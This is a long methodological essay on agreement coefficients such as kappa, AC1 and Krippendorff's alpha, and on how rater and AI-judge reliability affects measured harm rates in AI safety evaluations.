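Earlier answers can't shift the standard of an automated judge that reads each answer separately, but an answer's wording can still affect its verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 as safety judges. It paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the copy, including the harmful content, was unchanged, so the correct verdict was a tie.

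Nine of the eleven judges favoured the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose it, with a net score of 97 on a scale where 100 means the apology always wins. Command R preferred the version without the apology (-49), and Command R Plus was almost neutral (-2). Length mattered much less. When the researchers reworded answers to be longer with the same meaning, scores ranged from -25 to 8, and several judges preferred the shorter version.

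The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, while lengthening them changed it by no more than about 2.

These experiments show that wording can change a judge's safety verdict, but they measured preferences between two answers, not agreement on harm labels for each rated model. Judges who react to apologies in opposite ways would probably disagree more about a model that often apologizes, while judges who react the same way could agree more closely but make the same mistakes. An evaluator can detect a style effect by rewriting an answer's opening without changing its content and checking whether the judge's label changes. Testing a judge only against human labels could miss this effect, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that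 judges closer to people's verdicts were not necessarily less sensitive to wording.

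## Do other agreement coefficients remove the problem?

Kappa and alpha can fall sharply when a model becomes safer, even if the raters are as accurate as before. Statisticians have proposed several replacements that keep the form $(A_o - A_e)/(1 - A_e)$ but estimate chance agreement, $A_e$, differently. These coefficients stay high on a safe model's answers, but they do so even when the raters cannot recognize harm.

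### Other ways to estimate chance

The simplest replacement assumes that inattentive raters would use every label equally often. With $K$ labels, chance agreement is then $1/K$, whatever labels the raters gave. Brennan and Prediger recommended this in 1981 for studies where raters aren't told how many items belong under each label. With two labels, the coefficient is $2A_o - 1$.

Byrt and colleagues reached the same two-label formula in 1993 and called it prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. They replaced the two kinds of agreement in the raters' table with their average, did the same for the two kinds of disagreement, and calculated kappa. If two raters both call 99 of 100 answers harmless and disagree on the other, PABAK is 0.98. But the adjusted table contains 49.5 answers that both raters call harmful, when the real data contain none. PABAK is observed agreement on a different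 scale, so 90 per cent agreement always becomes 0.80.

AC1 makes a more specific assumption about when raters guess. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, supposes that raters label some items with certainty and toss a fair coin on the rest. If at least one rater guesses on an item, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of all labels that are "harmful". This equals 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Half of it is chance agreement:

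$$A_e = 2q(1-q)$$

AC1 is meant to be the share of items on which raters agree after all the lucky agreements have gone from the set. For $K$ labels, with $\pi_c$ as the share of labels in category $c$, the chance term becomes

$$A_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, compares kappa and AC1 using the example of two clinicians who sorted 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes and agreed on 65. Chance agreement is 0.48 under kappa and 0.26 under AC1, so kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53.

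AC2 extends AC1 to graded scales by giving partial credit for near misses. Each pair of grades has a weight, from 1 for a perfect match down to 0 for opposite ends of the scale. Observed agreement is the average weight over pairs of ratings of the same answer, and chance agreement is

$$A_e = \frac{T_w}{K(K-1)}\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

where $T_w$ is the sum of the weights over all $K^2$ combinations of grades. If only perfect matches earn credit, $T_w = K$ and AC2 is the same as AC1.

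### The same raters under each coefficient

Take again the two raters who catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and pass 95 per cent of harmless ones.

| Truly harmful answers | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.3% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 89.7% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 90.1% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2% | 90.3% | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

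The three coefficients are nearly equal when half the answers are harmful. As harm becomes rarer, kappa drops by 0.59 while AC1 rises by 0.17, even though the raters' skill stays the same. AC1 therefore also depends on the rated model, but in the opposite direction to kappa. This fits Meta's Llama 2 evaluation, where AC1 and AC2 were higher for models with few violations.

AC1 rises mostly because its chance term shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11, and partly because observed agreement rises. Vach and Gerke point out that $2q(1-q)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies would *disagree*. Kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from such raters, whereas AC1 compares it with their expected disagreement. The more one label dominates, the less these raters would disagree, so AC1 is higher for the same observed agreement.

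AC1 also varies less than kappa from sample to sample. Gwet simulated two raters labelling 100 items, 95 per cent of them positive, with each rater guessing on 5 per cent of the items. Across repeated samples, the standard deviation was about 0.16 for kappa and about 0.03 for AC1.

This stability can make AC1 insensitive to agreement on harmful answers. For the raters who both call 99 answers harmless and split on one, AC1 is 0.990. If we add one answer that both call harmful, AC1 is still 0.990, while kappa rises from 0 to about 0.66. The added answer is the only evidence that the two raters can recognize the same harm.

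### Raters who never read the answers

Suppose two raters skip the reading and mark 99 per cent of answers "safe" at random. They both say "safe" on 98.01 per cent of the answers and both say "harmful" on 0.01 per cent, so observed agreement is 0.9802. Kappa's chance agreement is also 0.9802, which makes kappa 0. For AC1, the calculation is

$$A_e = 2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0198, \qquad AC1 = \frac{0.9802 - 0.0198}{1 - 0.0198} = 0.98$$

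These inattentive raters have a higher AC1 than the careful raters in the table, who get 0.89 on a model that is harmful 1 per cent of the time. The careful raters' false alarms lower their AC1, while the inattentive raters disagree less often because they flag fewer responses.

The two pairs flag answers at different rates, so a fairer comparison gives both the same rate. At 1 per cent prevalence, each careful rater flags 5.9 per cent of the answers. Two people who flagged that share at random would have an AC1 of 0.88, only 0.02 below the careful raters. At 50 per cent prevalence, the careful raters would have an AC1 of 0.73 and the random ones almost 0. AC1 therefore distinguishes careful raters from random ones well when harm is common, but hardly at all when it is rare.

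AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as possible given how often each says yes. In Vach and Gerke's worst case, two raters each say yes to 90 per cent of the items and agree on only 80 per cent, which gives a kappa of -0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. The AI judges in Khandelwal's study also had the lowest possible agreement, and their AC1 works out to between 0.76 and 0.85.

The problem also affects the AC2 values that Ford and colleagues published. If all the grades that raters gave to Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers were randomly reassigned, AC2 would still be about 0.92, compared with the reported 0.964. This is a rough estimate from the published rating counts, and it assumes that near misses earned credit according to squared distance.

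For GPT-4o, shuffled grades would give about 0.77, compared with a reported 0.948. The reported value is thus about 77 per cent of the way from the shuffled value to perfect agreement, while Claude's is about 55 per cent. This comparison ranks GPT-4o above Claude, as alpha does, whereas AC2 ranks Claude higher. Counting refusals as a separate sixth grade would hardly change the shuffled value for Claude.

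### Gwet's defence

Gwet considers it implausible that every rating could be a guess, because raters look at the same items and usually know what they are seeing. The handbook chapter cites Grove and colleagues, who wrote in 1981 that diagnosticians classify textbook cases with little error and may guess on the others. Gwet argues that if raters put all the items under one label, they "must know what they are doing".

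The inattentive pair cannot exist in Gwet's model, because it treats a guess as a fair coin toss. Raters who guessed on everything would call half the answers harmful, and their AC1 would be 0. Gwet also rejects guesses that lean toward one label. He says that a rater who thinks one label is more likely should choose it, and that this choice is not random.

Much therefore depends on how harm raters behave when they are bored or unsure. After a long run of harmless answers, it is easy to mark the next one "safe" without judging it, and two raters who both did this would agree. An automated judge can also be biased toward "safe", as GPT-4.1-mini seems to have been in *MultiBreak*. Gwet's model treats these labels as knowledge rather than chance.

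The model also gives an implausible result at the other extreme, when half the answers are harmful. The formula then implies that at least one of the raters in the table guesses on more than 99 per cent of the answers, although each rater is right at least 90 per cent of the time. An even split of labels suggests guessing only if we know that harmful and harmless answers are not equally common.

In Gwet's example of the kappa paradox, two raters both said yes to 118 of 125 people and disagreed on the other seven. AC1 is 0.94, and Scott's pi, which nearly equals alpha here, is -0.03. Gwet considers the low value hard to justify, though Krippendorff's defence of alpha would apply to it.

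Gwet also tested the coefficients by simulation, with 95 per cent of items positive. When both raters guessed on 5 per cent of items, AC1 was within 1 per cent of the true reliability, while kappa was 32 to 39 per cent too low. When one rater guessed on 20 per cent of items, kappa was 56 to 60 per cent too low and AC1 was at most about 2 per cent too low. Vach and Gerke object that Gwet defined "true" reliability within the framework that produced AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closest. The simulated raters were also equally likely to choose either label when they guessed. The simulation shows that AC1 works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot show whether real raters meet them.

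Some evidence from real raters favours AC1. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, studied interviews with 67 psychiatric patients in Thailand. Pairs of raters judged whether each patient had any of twelve personality disorders. Across the four pairs for which the coefficients were compared, kappa ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 ranged from 0.752 to 1 and stayed close to the percentage of agreement. In one pair, one rater diagnosed avoidant personality disorder in one of eight patients and the other in none. They agreed on 88 per cent of the patients, but kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.858.

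The researchers, who included Gwet, concluded that AC1 was superior. They showed that AC1 is more stable, but not that it is more accurate, because they had no independent diagnosis to check the raters against. In ten of the 48 comparisons, neither rater found a single case. Kappa is undefined for such comparisons, but the study records it as 1. For paranoid personality disorder, kappa was therefore 1 for a pair who found no cases and 0 for a pair in which one rater found one. These results are a good reason to distrust kappa when there are so few cases, but using AC1 instead does not make up for the lack of cases.

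### A test against known answers

The fullest experimental test comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people in 53 cities judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. They paired the judgments and drew from 9,950 pairs to build 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions varied in the number of labels (two to eight), the difficulty of the comparison and how unevenly the correct answers were spread over the labels.

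The researchers estimated lucky agreement from the raters' mistakes. A rater who can't tell the two longest bars apart should pick the wrong one as often as the right one, so for every pair of raters who guessed and agreed on the wrong bar, another pair should have guessed and agreed on the right one. Lucky agreement is then twice the agreement on wrong answers. The researchers subtracted it from observed agreement to get "true" reliability, which they compared with seven coefficients.

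| Measure | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.130 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.093 |
| Brennan and Prediger's coefficient | 69% | 0.096 |
| Kappa | 31% | 0.324 |
| Alpha | 31% | 0.323 |

Kappa did worst when one label dominated. As the split of correct answers went from 50:50 to 99:1, true reliability hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.56, and AC1 rose from 0.59 to 0.62, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. These raters did not guess more when the labels were uneven, so kappa's much larger allowance for chance was wrong for them.

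AC1 had a different weakness, which was that its value depended too much on the number of labels. Between two labels and eight, true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58, while AC1 rose from 0.47 to 0.66 and Brennan and Prediger's coefficient rose from 0.40 to 0.64. AC1 may therefore be somewhat too low for yes/no harm labels and too high for finer scales. None of the coefficients tracked difficulty properly, although lucky agreement rose from 2 per cent on the easiest comparisons to 38 per cent on the hardest.

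These results are good evidence that attentive raters guess far less than kappa assumes, but the ranking of the coefficients depends on how true reliability is defined. Zhao and colleagues define it as observed agreement minus lucky agreement, so observed agreement was likely to predict it well. They also leave out the final step of kappa and AC1, which is to divide by one minus chance agreement. On average, people agreed on 68.5 per cent of the judgments, of which 13 percentage points were luck, leaving 0.555. Dividing by 0.87 would raise this to about 0.64. AC1's average of 0.60 is too high by the first definition and too low by the second, while kappa's average of 0.24 is far too low by both.

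Kappa's defenders can also reject the yardstick, because it measures agreement rather than what they mean by reliability. The dispute predates the experiment. In 2013, Krippendorff published a dissent from earlier criticism by members of the same team, and two of them replied in 2016.

The experiment leaves out the most important case for harm ratings, in which raters come to expect one label. The researchers did not tell participants how common each label would be and varied the frequencies at random, so nobody could learn what to expect. A panel that rates a very safe model can soon learn that most of the model's answers are harmless. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing such expectations in a follow-up. Judging the length of a bar is also simpler than deciding whether advice could help a criminal.

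### Opposite choices in 2026

AI researchers have not settled on one coefficient. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) study whether AI judges favour answers that display citations. Two people checked the test material and agreed on 92 per cent of the 200 pairs of answers meant to be equally good. For these pairs, the paper reports a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. It omits Cohen's kappa because kappa "is known to collapse" when the labels are skewed.

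Both people called 183 of the pairs equivalent, so they agreed on at most one non-equivalent pair, and kappa is about 0.1. The high agreement supports the claim that most of the pairs were equivalent, which the check was meant to test, but it gives almost no evidence that these people would agree on which pairs were not. Another part of the same study provides better evidence. There, they labelled 200 pairs with a much more even mix of verdicts and agreed on 98 per cent, which would give a kappa of about 0.96.

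Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in their marketing study, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*. They examined 7,763 cases in which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models recommended a particular brand, and classified each failure by stage: the brand never came up, it came up in the search but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The two companies' models failed at the same stage in 95.1 per cent of cases. Because the first stage accounted for about 96 per cent of each company's failures, chance agreement was 93.0 per cent and kappa was 0.29. Jack and colleagues call this kappa "more honest" than the raw figure.

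AC1 for the same table is about 0.95, so it would have supported the raw figure. But in the 450 cases where at least one company's models got past the first stage, the two companies' models failed at the same stage only 14.9 per cent of the time, so kappa is the better warning here. Jack and colleagues still base their main conclusion on raw agreement, which rises from 81.2 per cent for the best-known brands to 99.6 per cent for regional ones. The share of cases in which both failed at the first stage rises similarly, from 76.8 to 99.6 per cent, so the trend mostly reflects a dominant label.

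### Why kappa's verbal bands do not fit AC1

Researchers who switch to AC1 often keep Landis and Koch's labels, under which anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Wongpakaran and colleagues did so, and one pair of raters' agreement on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder went from "moderate" by kappa to "substantial" by AC1. For the raters in the earlier table, agreement on the model that is harmful 1 per cent of the time would go from "slight" to "almost perfect".

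Landis and Koch wrote their bands for kappa, on which 0 always means that raters agreed no more than independent raters with the same label frequencies would. On AC1, the value for such raters depends on how often they use each label:

| Answers each rater flags at random | Kappa | AC1 | Landis and Koch's word for that AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.00 | Slight |
| 20% | 0 | 0.53 | Moderate |
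| 10% | 0 | 0.78 | Substantial |
| 5% | 0 | 0.90 | Almost perfect |
| 1% | 0 | 0.98 | Almost perfect |

Raising the cut-offs would not solve this. An AC1 of 0.78 is well above the value random labels would give for a model whose answers raters flag half the time, but equal to that value for a model whose answers they flag a tenth of the time. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices* applies to AC2 a more cautious method, proposed by Gwet, for assigning the bands. The method allows for the coefficient's margin of error and picks the band that the data support with 95 per cent confidence. This guards against small samples, but a large sample of random labels would still get a high band.

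Vach and Gerke say that pressing researchers to replace kappa with AC1 while keeping kappa's bands is an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits" of poor rating schemes. They also oppose averaging the two coefficients in a meta-analysis. They do not rule out using AC1 separately, with its own scale of interpretation. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also consider kappa's bands inappropriate for AC1. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a 2025 study of growth marks in children's teeth, reports kappa alongside AC1 because, it notes, nobody has yet set thresholds for AC1.

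## Should agreement be computed per model or over all models together?

Van Doren and Ford calculated their headline alpha of 0.799 over all four models' answers together. Someone who saw only this figure would think the labels almost reliable enough to use without reservation, and would not know that alpha was 0.534 on Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers. The study of delusional users has the same problem, since its pooled alpha of 0.761 covers four models whose own alphas were below zero.

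### What pooling does to alpha

The variance of pooled ratings is the average variance within each model's ratings plus the variance between the models' mean ratings. If every model has the same number of ratings and alpha uses interval distances, then

$$\alpha_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_W + \sigma^2_B}$$

where $\sigma^2_E$ is the average rater disagreement, $\sigma^2_W$ the average variance within models and $\sigma^2_B$ the variance between their means. A per-model alpha has no $\sigma^2_B$, because one model has only one mean. In a pooled alpha, raters get credit for noticing that one model is generally worse than another, even if they cannot tell that model's own answers apart.

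The rating counts that Ford and colleagues published give mean ratings of 1.21 for Claude, 1.49 for GPT-4o, 2.03 for Qwen VL Plus and 2.76 for Pixtral 12B. The variance between these means is about 0.35 and the average variance within models is about 1.63, for a total of about 1.98. The earlier estimates of rater disagreement average 0.43, so the predicted pooled alpha is $1 - 0.43/1.98 = 0.78$, close to the reported 0.799. This prediction is approximate, as are the values for the other pools in the table, which the researchers did not report.

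| Answers in the pool | Variance within models | Variance between means | Rater disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone | 0.52 | none | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Claude and GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Claude and Pixtral 12B | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| All except Pixtral 12B | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| All four | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Claude and Pixtral 12B together have a higher alpha than either has alone (0.534 and 0.689), because their mean harm ratings are far apart. But adding a very harmful model does not always raise pooled alpha. Adding Pixtral 12B to the other three models barely changes it, because Pixtral 12B increases rater disagreement as well as the spread of ratings.

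The differences between the models' mean ratings account for only about 0.04 of the pooled alpha of 0.78. Without them, alpha would be about 0.74, which is the average of the four per-model alphas weighted by the variance of each model's ratings. Claude has 8 per cent of the weight and Pixtral 12B has 40 per cent. If the raters had graded Claude's answers with no reliability at all, the pooled alpha would have dropped only to about 0.75. A pooled alpha is therefore very weak evidence of how reliably raters graded the safest model in the pool.

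The same goes for Van Doren and Ford's nearly equal alphas for text-only prompts and prompts with images. Each alpha covers all four models, so prompt type could still have affected agreement on individual models.

### Signal for one purpose, error for another

Which alpha an evaluator needs depends on what the labels are for. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, can help an evaluator choose. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term, while generalizability theory divides it among sources such as raters, test items and occasions. The researcher first decides what to compare. Differences between those things are the signal, and other variation counts as error if it could change the comparison.

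Suppose an evaluator wants to tell one model's answers apart, for example to pick out the harmful ones for further training. The signal is the variation between that model's answers, so the per-model alpha applies and the pooled one is too flattering. However, alpha describes a single rater's labels. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many researchers work with averaged ratings but report the reliability of individual ones, which understates how good their data are. The standard formula for the average of $k$ raters is

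$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With an alpha of 0.534, the average of three raters' grades has a reliability of 0.77. About sixteen raters graded each of Claude's answers, and the average of sixteen raters' grades has a reliability of 0.95. The panel's average grades may therefore separate Claude's answers quite well, although one rater's grades do not. Averaging does not remove errors that all the raters share.

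If the evaluator wants to rank models by mean harm instead, variation between answers becomes a source of error, because a model's mean depends on which prompts it happened to get. The dependability of the means is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_B}{\sigma^2_B + \dfrac{\sigma^2_A}{n_A} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_E}{n_A n_R}}$$

where $\sigma^2_A$ is the true variation between answers within a model, $n_A$ is the number of answers per model and $n_R$ the number of raters per answer. For Van Doren and Ford's models, $\sigma^2_A$ is about $1.63 - 0.43 = 1.20$. One rating of one answer says very little about which model is more harmful, and the formula gives 0.18. With 726 answers per model and sixteen raters per answer, it gives more than 0.99. Even 42 answers per model with one rating each would be enough for 0.90.

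Claude and GPT-4o have the closest means, 0.28 of a grade apart. By the same reasoning, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, so the low alpha on Claude's answers hardly affects the ranking.

This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent from one answer to the next. A rater who is strict about everything does not distort the ranking, because the same people rated all four models, but a rater who is strict about one model's style in particular does, and collecting more answers will not correct this. In the extreme case, where all the disagreement about Claude and GPT-4o came from raters consistently favoring or disfavoring one of them, the standard error would be about 0.17 and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. These cases cannot be told apart using an alpha. Some disagreement is consistent, as with the psychiatrist who gave nearly every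 answer a 2 on boundaries, though that applied to all the models.

An evaluator may also want the harm rate of a single model. Raters' general strictness matters here because it can't cancel out as it would in a comparison between two models. Van Doren and Ford's regression gave each rater a separate threshold, and these thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.66 in log-odds. If a typical rater has a 10 per cent chance of calling an answer harmful, a rater one standard deviation stricter has about an 18 per cent chance. Neither pooled nor per-model alpha measures the resulting error in the harm rate.

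### When rankings hold up and when they do not

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) distinguished early on between judging individual answers and comparing models. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers put 300 questions to seven models, and three people scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as accuracy and tone. Alpha, computed separately for each model, ranged from 0.46 to 0.62 for accuracy and from 0.25 to 0.48 for tone. Raters also ticked specific faults. Bulian and colleagues concluded that agreement on these faults was too low to recommend using three raters to judge individual answers, but that the setup was good enough to compare models because the confidence intervals around the models' mean scores were fairly narrow.

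They also warned that alpha can be misleadingly low when most answers get the same high score. Two raters' style scores differed by an average of 0.79 points for GPT-4's answers and 0.76 for those of InstructGPT (turbo), an older OpenAI model. Yet alpha was 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for InstructGPT (turbo).

The narrow intervals do not cover every error in the ranking. The raters saw critiques that GPT-4 had written of each answer, including its own answers. When the researchers planted faults in 30 answers, a majority of three raters caught 77 per cent of them with the critiques and 60 per cent without. If GPT-4 was better at finding faults in some models' answers than in others, the means would be biased no matter how many answers the raters scored. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that the faults GPT-4 finds will probably vary by model.

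*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tests whether AI judges can rank systems as people do despite poor agreement on individual verdicts. Five AI judges compared pairs of answers from nine systems in about 4,000 contests that people had already voted on. The median kappa between a judge and the human votes was only 0.217. Even so, two judges each reversed the human ordering of only two of the 36 pairs of systems. Two more judges each reversed six pairs, and the fifth reversed 15. A majority vote of all five reversed four, more than either of the two best judges.

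A judge can therefore rank systems well despite low agreement on verdicts, but won't always do so. All five rankings were within the range that random errors could have produced, so with only nine systems, the rankings alone were not enough to tell whether a judge was biased or merely noisy.

Sometimes the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model) is a larger source of error than the raters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to five models on four benchmarks, each under four scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, which measures how well the models' ranking would hold if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed, was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. It was projected to reach only 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. The researchers concluded that their data did not support using a single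 safety score in deployment decisions. Van Doren and Ford's ranking could likewise be very dependable for more prompts of the same kind and still change on a different benchmark.

Pooling can also lower a coefficient. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, found reliability of about 0.87 within each of two writing tasks but 0.773 over both together. The coefficient compared writers, so a writer who did better on one task than on the other added error. A pooled alpha for harm compares answers instead, so a difference between models counts as signal.

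The theory requires researchers to say what wider set of raters or conditions their sample represents. *ASSERT* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI systems, does not use the theory for this reason. Its researchers chose their AI judges deliberately, as reasonable options, and do not regard them as a sample from any larger set. Treating seventeen trained annotators as a sample of possible annotators is easier to defend.

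### Zero agreement on the best grant proposals

Researchers who study grant review have argued about what a low coefficient means when nearly all the items are good. In 2018, Pier and colleagues published a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded. From 83 ratings they estimated a reliability of exactly 0, with a 95 per cent interval up to 0.14, and reported "no agreement among reviewers". They cautioned that the result might not hold for all applications, but a later article cited it to support the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

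*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) tested that inference on two sets of scores that included the weak proposals. One set had 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), each with three scores from 1 to 5. The other was a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, most with three scores from 1 to 9. Single-reviewer reliability was 0.37 for AIBS and 0.34 for NIH. Both are ordinary for the field, since *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers at major funders. The reliability of the three-reviewer average, which AIBS uses for its decisions, was 0.64 for AIBS and 0.61 for NIH.

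Erosheva and colleagues then sorted the proposals by average score and recalculated reliability for only the best ones. The estimate was zero or almost zero in both sets until they included roughly the best 70 per cent. When they started from the worst proposals instead, the estimate began to rise after they had included about 45 per cent. The reviewers and their scores stayed the same, and only the range of proposals changed.

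The estimation method is a second cause of zeros. The usual method takes the variation between proposals' average scores, subtracts the variation that reviewers' errors would produce, and reports zero if the result is negative. With two or three reviewers per proposal, the result can easily be negative by chance when the true value is small but positive. Alpha, by contrast, can fall below zero.

Their sorting probably exaggerates the effect, because they selected proposals using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. A proposal that reached the top group because errors raised its average score is counted as good, but its reviewers' disagreement remains in the data. If scores follow a normal distribution and single-reviewer reliability is 0.34, keeping the best 69 per cent by the average of three scores reduces the estimate to about 0.07, whereas selecting the same share by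 true quality would reduce it only to about 0.20. Pier's proposals had won funding in an earlier, separate review, so this problem does not apply to them in the same way.

Erosheva and colleagues also object to the validity of the low figures, arguing that only reliability over the full range is meaningful for the task the reviewers were given. The agencies had asked reviewers to judge each proposal against the whole range of possible submissions. A reviewer doing that may concentrate on separating the weak proposals from the rest and make few distinctions among the best. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, a shorter paper by the same group, advises researchers who do calculate reliability on a narrow range to call it "local".

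### Does the argument apply to a safe model?

Part of the argument about grant review applies here. Van Doren and Ford's raters applied one scale to answers from all four models, just as the grant reviewers applied one scale to all proposals. An alpha of 0.534 on Claude's answers is therefore not evidence that the raters graded arbitrarily, just as zero reliability among funded proposals does not show that the reviewers did.

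But Claude's answers include every harmful one it gave to these prompts, and 212 of the ratings were 5s. Raters had some chances to recognize severe harm, though not many, and a low alpha can show that they failed to agree on it. Reviewers of funded proposals had no comparable chance to recognize a bad proposal, because the bad ones had already been removed.

Global reliability also has no fixed meaning for models, because there is no equivalent of the full set of applications that a funding agency receives. Researchers choose which models to test, and Claude's answers could be part of a pool with an alpha of 0.74 or 0.79 depending on which other models are included. Statistical corrections for a narrow range do not solve this, because they assume that errors are the same size throughout the range, and these raters disagreed far more about some models than about others.

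The local question may also be the most important one. Erosheva and colleagues accept that when an agency funds fewer than one application in ten, it needs to know whether reviewers can distinguish among the best. Similarly, a developer with a mostly safe model needs raters who can find the few harmful answers among hundreds of harmless ones, and a high pooled alpha does not show that they can. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that people might make finer distinctions if that were their only task, perhaps by comparing proposals directly instead of scoring them. A harm panel could likewise compare the few answers that at least one rater had flagged.

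Erosheva and colleagues discuss assessing raters by directly reporting the variance of their errors, which measures noise on the rating scale. By the earlier estimates, a typical error was about half a grade on Claude's answers and nine-tenths of a grade on Pixtral 12B's. Adding another model to the study changes neither figure.

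## What does an agreement figure say about the measured rate of harm?

False alarms raise the measured harm rate and missed harm lowers it, but both reduce agreement. Suppose two raters label 1,000 answers. They both flag 55 as harmful, both pass 855, and disagree on the other 90, of which each rater flags 45. Each has flagged 100 answers, so the measured harm rate is 10 per cent. Observed agreement is 91 per cent and kappa is 0.50.

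We would expect these counts if 5.3 per cent of the answers were harmful and the raters caught every one, but also flagged one harmless answer in twenty. We would also expect them if 18.2 per cent were harmful and the raters never flagged a harmless answer, but missed 45 per cent of the harmful ones. Kappa, alpha and AC1 are all calculated from the same counts, so we can't use any of them to tell which case is real.

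A low alpha on a safe model's answers does not show that the model's low measured harm rate is wrong. If 1 per cent of the answers are harmful, and each rater misses half of them but wrongly flags an equal number of harmless answers, kappa is only 0.24, but the measured rate is still 1 per cent.

A third rater could distinguish the two cases in the first example, but only if the raters make their mistakes independently. All three raters would then flag about 53 answers in the first case and about 30 in the second.

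### Raters who make the same mistakes

AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each judge matched the reference label 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

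The three judges averaged 71 per cent accuracy on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, by Hossain and colleagues' formula. Their majority vote was right on 68 per cent of the pairs, so voting did not improve on the average judge.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 per cent of the labels hardly changed their results for ten weaker judges, but label errors would matter more for judges that are rarely wrong.

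*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a larger panel. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 per cent), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated safety judges with human labels of jailbreak answers. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges almost all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with the human labels. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient about safety than the stricter clinician. Human panels can share mistakes too, because the training that brings raters into agreement also teaches them to interpret the scale the same way.

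### Label errors when harm is rare

Even independent errors can badly distort the measured rate of harm when the true rate is low. The table shows the rate a rater would report if they caught 90 per cent of harmful answers and passed 95 per cent of harmless ones.

| True harm rate | Measured harm rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
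| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 96% |

When the true rate of harm is 1 per cent, the measured rate is nearly six times as high. A doubling of harm from 1 to 2 per cent also barely shows in the labels, as in the earlier comparison of two such models.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$, or Youden's J. Here J is 0.85, so the true difference of one point is measured as 0.85 points. Although one model's true rate is twice the other's, the ratio of the measured rates is close to one because both also include about five points of false alarms.

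For this rater, missed harm and false alarms cancel out when the true rate of harm is one third. The rater's labels overstate harm for models below that rate and understate it for models above it.

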